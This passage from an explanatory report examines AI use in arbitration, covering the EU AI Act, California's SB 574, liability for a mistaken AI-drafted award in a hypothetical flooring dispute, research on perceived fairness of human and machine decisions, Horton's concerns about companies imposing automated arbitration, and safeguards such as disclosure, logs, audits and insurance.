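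The Act's definition of AI covers systems that infer how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions, not only those that generate text. A model that learns a range from past awards would probably qualify as AI, so the EU could regulate a binding range that California doesn't. Software that only follows rules people wrote, as much of e-Court's did, would probably remain outside both laws. One of the Act's recitals says AI may support judges, but the final decision must remain a human activity. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties by themselves.

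Arbitration institutions have also published guidance, including the AAA's standards and, according to Bloomberg Government, JAMS guidelines for handling cases that involve AI systems. Such documents generally bind an arbitrator only if the parties' contract or the institution's rules adopt them, but they can still influence a court. Although the Quebec case concerned an arbitrator, Sheehan relied partly on the Canadian Judicial Council's 2024 guidelines, which bar judges from delegating decisions to a computer program.

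### Where each arrangement stands

The table shows the law as of December 2026, assuming both parties knowingly agreed to the arrangement. Without that agreement, a party could challenge any arrangement except ordinary assistance on the ground that succeeded in Quebec.

| Arrangement | Legal position |
|---|---|
| Machine decides alone | In the United States, parties can agree to it, but a court may refuse to treat the result as an award. Dutch law requires a human arbitrator. |
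| Machine decides, human takes referred or appealed cases | Decisions that no human considers have the same problem. A case that a human decides afresh should produce an ordinary award. |
| Machine drafts, human signs | Probably enforceable if the human really reviews the case. Doubtful in California from January 2027. |
| Machine sets a binding range | Untested. The best argument for it is that parties may already limit an arbitrator's power. SB 574 probably doesn't cover a purely statistical model. |
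| Machine advises | Generally acceptable if the arbitrator checks the advice and makes the decision. California will require disclosure of generative AI information from outside the record. |

SB 574 may also not cover fully automated arbitration, because it forbids "an arbitrator" to delegate, and if a machine decides alone, there may be no arbitrator. A provider could escape the ban by removing the human, but it would then have more trouble persuading a court that the result was an award. Fortuna has a human sign every Arbitrus award, which makes the award look more conventional but also lets a losing party in California accuse the signer of delegating.

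The flooring companies could avoid some of this uncertainty when they write their subcontract. If they want an AI-drafted award, the clause should name the system, describe what it will do and state that a human arbitrator will make the final decision. If they want a binding range, the clause should state who calculates the range and when, and that the arbitrator has no power to award an amount outside it. A clause can't guarantee that a court will enforce the award, but the losing company would find it much harder to claim that it had expected something else.

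## Who answers for a wrong award, and who chooses the system

A clear clause makes an award easier to enforce, even when the award is wrong. Suppose the general contractor wrote the flooring subcontract and picked the AI system named in it. The subcontractor uploads a photograph showing that the contractor left the slab wet, so the subcontractor should receive its full $24,000. The system fails to account for the photograph, attributes the problem to the adhesive and deducts the contractor's whole repair bill, leaving an award of $15,000. The subcontractor wants to know who will answer for the missing $9,000.

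### Following the $9,000

The subcontractor can't sue the arbitrator. American courts give arbitrators much the same immunity as judges, even for careless decisions, because an arbitrator who feared a lawsuit might favour whichever party was more likely to sue. The immunity usually extends to the institution that runs the arbitration. In *Forced Robot Arbitration*, Horton (2024) counts about twenty states that have passed the Revised Uniform Arbitration Act, which writes both protections into statute.

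The company that made the AI model has a weaker claim to immunity, since it neither decides cases nor administers them. But the subcontractor has no contract with the company, and without one, American courts are often reluctant to allow a negligence suit over a purely financial loss. The subcontractor would also have to prove that the model caused the mistake, rather than the institution's instructions or the software that converted the photograph.

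The contractor gained $9,000 from the error, but choosing a system that both companies accepted isn't wrongful. A court is unlikely to correct the award either, because its review is narrow. If a court does set an award aside, as in Quebec, the party who challenged it gets a new arbitration but no compensation.

| Arrangement | Who could have prevented the error | Who can explain the award |
|---|---|---|
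| Machine decides alone | The provider, by testing the system better | Nobody, beyond any written reasons |
| Machine decides, human takes referred or appealed cases | The provider, by referring more cases, or the subcontractor, by appealing | A human, if the case reached one |
| Machine drafts, human signs | The arbitrator | The arbitrator, if she read the file |
| Machine sets a binding range | Whoever set the ceiling of $18,500 | The arbitrator for her findings, the provider for the ceiling |
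| Machine advises | The arbitrator | The arbitrator |

Nobody has to compensate the subcontractor for a wrong award under any of these arrangements. Human arbitrators who miss the photograph in ordinary arbitration are also immune, but parties who hear about the mistake can stop appointing them. Parties have less influence over the AAA's AI Arbitrator, because the software picks the human.

Confidentiality protects everyone involved still further, because each losing company sees only its own award and has no reason to suspect a pattern.

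*International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator* (Er, Smiley and colleagues, 2025) collects comments from practitioners. One of them, Daniel Guadalupe, asks whether the AI, its human supervisors or both would be responsible for a defective award, but leaves the question open.

### The person who signs

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system they barely controlled fails. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. An arbitrator who signs an AI's draft could end up in this position, because her name is on the $15,000 award while the people who chose the model and wrote its instructions remain anonymous.

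An arbitrator inside a binding range would deserve the blame least, because she might have to sign an award that contradicts her own findings.

In the same collection, Antoine Smiley and Eugenie Rogers defend the signature, arguing that it makes someone with professional duties responsible for the decision and gives the parties a person to hold to account. An arbitrator who can lose her reputation has an incentive to check the draft, but it may be small.

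Suppose an arbitrator needs four hours, worth $2,000, to check a draft properly. If 5 percent of drafts contain a serious error and the losing party notices one in ten of those, skipping the check leads to a complaint in one case out of 200. Self-interest alone would make her check only if a complaint cost her more than $400,000. If an audit exposed half the errors, that threshold would fall to $80,000. Many arbitrators will check anyway because they take pride in their work, but a provider shouldn't rely on that when it could make errors more likely to be discovered.

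Lisa Richman and Jessica Sabbath, also in the collection, point out that if the arbitrator analyses all the evidence herself, the AI's first decision may save little time or money. A provider that advertises both large savings and a human who is fully responsible for the award should therefore publish how long its arbitrators spend on each case.

### What people accept as fair

An AI-assisted award looks fairer when a human signs it, even if the signer did little. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 7,651 people judged sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and had the final say. People generally see a machine's decisions as less fair than a human's, but adding the human reviewer closed this gap, even when the reviewer's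 scrutiny was minimal. The gap closed fully among White and conservative participants and only partly among others.

This is a problem for draft and review because it suggests that a provider can win most of the public's approval by paying someone to sign awards after very little reading. We therefore can't use public approval to judge whether human oversight works. The participants were also judging other people's cases, and someone who had just lost $9,000 might care more about how long the reviewer spent.

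*AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller experiment that also found that full automation lowers perceived fairness. The 264 participants rated legal decisions after learning whether a human, an AI or both had made them.

Agreeing in advance to let a machine decide may not make people happier with its decisions. Neuroscience News' *People Prefer AI in Fairness-Related Decisions* describes an experiment on dividing earnings in which people preferred an algorithm as the decision-maker. They were then less satisfied with its decisions than with a human's and rated them less fair. A party that consented to an automated award may therefore still reject it after losing, so its anger is weak evidence that it never consented.

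People also care which part of the work the machine does. Barysė and Sarel surveyed 269 Lithuanians in 2021, just over half of whom had experience of the courts. They divided a judge's work into gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. For each stage, respondents chose which of five levels of automation, from none to full, would best ensure a fair verdict.

For gathering information, 40 percent of respondents chose the middle level of automation, at which a computer filters the material and highlights what is relevant. For each later stage, only 17 to 21 percent chose the middle level, and a low level was the most popular answer. Legal professionals were warier than other respondents of automating the final stage.

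The levels for selecting a decision resemble some arrangements in arbitration. At the low level, the human and the computer both rank the options and the human's ranking comes first, much like an arbitrator who records her own figure before opening the draft. At the high level, the computer shows a reduced set of options without explaining them, which is close to an unexplained binding range. The survey's results suggest that people would be reluctant to accept such a range. But the respondents were volunteers, not a representative sample, and they answered questions about courts before ChatGPT existed.

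Their preference for automated information gathering may also be misplaced, since an omission at that stage is the hardest mistake for the human to notice.

Arbitration professionals who use AI regularly trust it significantly more than those who don't, according to a survey by the American Arbitration Association (AAA) and the legal research company Jus Mundi, announced in *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026). People who already trust AI are more likely to use it, so the difference may not mean that using AI builds trust, as the title suggests. The AAA sells AI-led arbitration, so it benefits if readers believe that it does. Professionals' trust in a tool they operate also doesn't show that a losing party would trust the tool's decision.

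### When a company imposes the machine

Horton, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, is concerned with people who, unlike the two flooring companies, can't negotiate their arbitration clauses. He predicts that automated decisions will spread through the clauses that companies put in contracts with customers and workers. Research he cites found arbitration clauses in 81 percent of Fortune 100 companies' consumer contracts, and estimated that such clauses covered 60 million non-union American workers.

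Horton argues that machines would be easier to introduce in arbitration than in court. Unexplained decisions might violate the right to due process in court, but arbitrators already decide in private and often give no reasons. He adds that many of the disputes companies send to arbitration are simple and repetitive, such as debt collection or whether a worker is an employee or a contractor. A program called Blue J, built from 600 Canadian tax decisions, classified workers correctly more than 90 percent of the time. However, Horton describes this as its score on training data, which would make it weak evidence about new cases.

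Companies would also save money, especially when thousands of people file at once. Under a fee schedule that Horton cites, the AAA charged a company $300 a case for the first 500 cases, with the fee falling in steps to $75 after the 3,000th. If 5,000 workers filed claims, the company would owe $750,000 in fees. A machine could decide all 5,000 without the company paying an arbitrator for each one.

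Horton's main fear is that companies will learn how to win cases decided by a machine. In existing arbitration, the businesses that arbitrate most often already win more often, and one study found that an employee's chances of winning fell each time the employer arbitrated. Machines could also discourage claims. In a survey, 1,256 lawyers who represent employees reported accepting 19 percent of potential clients who were free to sue but only 11 percent of those who had to arbitrate. Horton expects lawyers to be even more sceptical of a robot arbitrator.

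Human arbitrators haven't always protected consumers from a company's choice of forum. The National Arbitration Forum handled 214,000 debt collection cases in 2006 and later agreed to stop taking such cases after regulators found it had extensive ties to the collection industry.

The best reply to Horton, which he partly makes himself, is that cheap decisions could open arbitration to people who now give up. Suppose 10,000 customers each have a valid claim for $200. If human arbitration is so much trouble that only 100 of them file and 90 win, they recover $18,000. If a free automated process attracts 2,000 customers and wrongly rejects 40 percent of them, the other 1,200 recover $240,000, so customers as a group are far better off even though the automated process errs more often.

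But the company in this example keeps more than $1.9 million because most customers never file, so it has little reason to make filing free. It has much more reason to automate the cases it brings itself, as the health insurers did at e-Court. Whether automation helps customers depends heavily on whose claims it makes cheaper. A state could require any company that uses automated arbitration against its customers to let them file their own claims on the same terms.

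Horton would let each state decide whether to allow automated arbitration. He reads the Federal Arbitration Act as covering only decisions by a person, which would mean no federal law forces courts to uphold a clause requiring arbitration by a machine. Many state laws also define an arbitrator as an individual, so he expects states would have to authorise automated arbitration before it could spread. He prefers this to a national ban because a ban would also stop two equally powerful businesses from choosing a machine to decide their disputes.

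So far, companies have had little chance to do what Horton fears. The AAA's AI Arbitrator doesn't take consumer claims, and although Arbitrus does, none of its awards seems to have become public.

### A clause that names a model

A company that imposes automated arbitration can also choose which model decides, and it could find the most favourable one by running its old disputes through several. One update to Claude raised Lemon's wins from 85 to 94 out of the same 99 disputes. For a company with 10,000 disputes a year, each for $200, a shift of nine percentage points is worth $180,000 a year. The same shift costs a customer with one dispute $18 on average, which is too little to justify researching the models.

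Horton notes that American judges readily strike down clauses that let one side pick the arbitrator alone. A customer could argue that naming a favourable model has the same effect. But a customer can't tell from a model's name which side it favours, and the company may be the only party with enough cases to find out. A few judges also read the Supreme Court's decisions as protecting such clauses from this kind of objection.

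If an arbitration clause names an exact model version, the parties lose the system they agreed on when its maker withdraws it. If the clause names only "the provider's current system", the provider can change the system, and with it the likely winner, without telling anyone, and its income depends on the companies that write the clauses. One compromise is to use the version in service when the dispute arose, so that neither side can gain by delaying its filing until a more favorable version is released.

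Ast and colleagues, writing for Wolters Kluwer, suggest that institutions keep lists of approved models with known characteristics. Each of the flooring companies might strike one model from a list of five, and the institution could then draw one of the remaining three at random. This would work less well for a customer who doesn't know which model to strike, so in consumer cases the institution should choose at random.

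### Making someone answer

Disclosing the model and its version is the easiest safeguard to adopt, and it suits every arrangement. Saluja and Chatterjee, in *AI in arbitration and its effect on juniors in law firms*, report that practitioners at a Singapore symposium called for more openness about tribunals' use of AI. Omer Er, in the practitioners' collection, wants institutions to disclose the extent of the AI's role and the data behind it, under rules that the parties can't waive. Two other contributors credit the AAA with being open about its model and training data, although its July 2026 release notes didn't name the underlying model.

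Disclosure also matters when an arbitrator uses AI on her own initiative. The Daily Journal describes a survey of 15 arbitrators in which one admitted using AI to summarise evidence and none admitted using it to draft awards, but such answers are hard to check.

A log would make the AI's part in an award easier to check, and it is most needed when the AI drafts the award and the arbitrator reviews it. It would record the documents the model received, its instructions, its draft and the arbitrator's changes. In the flooring dispute, the log might show that the subcontractor's upload failed, that the software couldn't read the photograph, or that the model described the wet slab correctly but drafted an award that didn't take it into account. The failed upload might be the subcontractor's own mistake, but the other two would be system failures that the arbitrator also missed.

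The log would reveal some of the arbitrators' deliberations, which are supposed to be secret. An institution could seal it and open it only to an independent reviewer after a serious complaint. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) would give the parties more access. It argues that the prompt behind an AI's legal analysis becomes evidence the other side can ask to see, and compares choosing a model to an expert witness choosing a scientific instrument.

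Published outcomes could reveal a pattern that no single party can see. California already requires arbitration companies to publish who won each consumer case, how much they won and how often the business had used the same arbitration company before. If the state also required the model's version, anyone could compare win rates before and after an update. They would need about 160 cases under each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in businesses' win rate from 86 to 95 percent. The comparison suits automated systems that decide many similar cases. It wouldn't show which version was right, and any difference might come from a change in the cases.

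Outside auditors could remove that last doubt by running the same files through both versions. They could also remove the photograph from a copy of the flooring file and see whether the award changed, which is impossible to test with a human arbitrator who has already seen the photograph. The American Arbitration Association's *How Trust and Transparency Are Shaping Arbitration’s Future* is therefore right that well-designed AI can be easier to audit than a person. But an audit can't protect anyone unless someone independent has access to the system and the case files.

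Internal controls are a poor substitute. The American Arbitration Association's *Most Organizations Have AI Governance; Few Say It Works in Practice* reports a survey in which 87 percent of respondents said their organisations had some form of AI governance, but only 22 percent said it worked effectively. Only a third had a defined process for when an AI system goes wrong. An institution that hasn't settled who handles such a problem isn't ready to decide cases without a human.

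A right to challenge the model before the decision would suit automated decisions and binding ranges best, because no human can fully correct the result later. Ast and colleagues compare this right to a party's right to object to a biased arbitrator, but leave open who could bring a challenge and on what grounds. The flooring subcontractor might show that the range was built almost entirely from general contractors' records, or that its coverage was much worse for small firms. Institutions would need to set a short deadline, because a party who could wait for the award would challenge the model only after losing.

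None of these measures would pay the subcontractor its $9,000. Insurance could, but ordinary liability insurance has little to cover as long as the law protects almost everyone involved from being sued. A provider would first have to promise by contract to compensate people for clear errors. If it decided 20,000 cases a year and got 3 percent wrong, it would make 600 errors. If those errors cost the losers an average of $2,000 each, and the losers could prove a fifth of them, the payments would come to $240,000 a year, or $12 a case.

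Insurance fits high-volume automated decisions best, because the cost per case is small and an insurer can estimate the error rate. Under draft and review, many complaints would concern judgment, such as whether $6,000 or $9,000 was a reasonable repair bill, and an insurer would struggle to call either figure a clear error. An insurer of automated awards would also have a financial reason to check the provider's accuracy claims. The winner could keep the award, so compensation wouldn't reopen the case.
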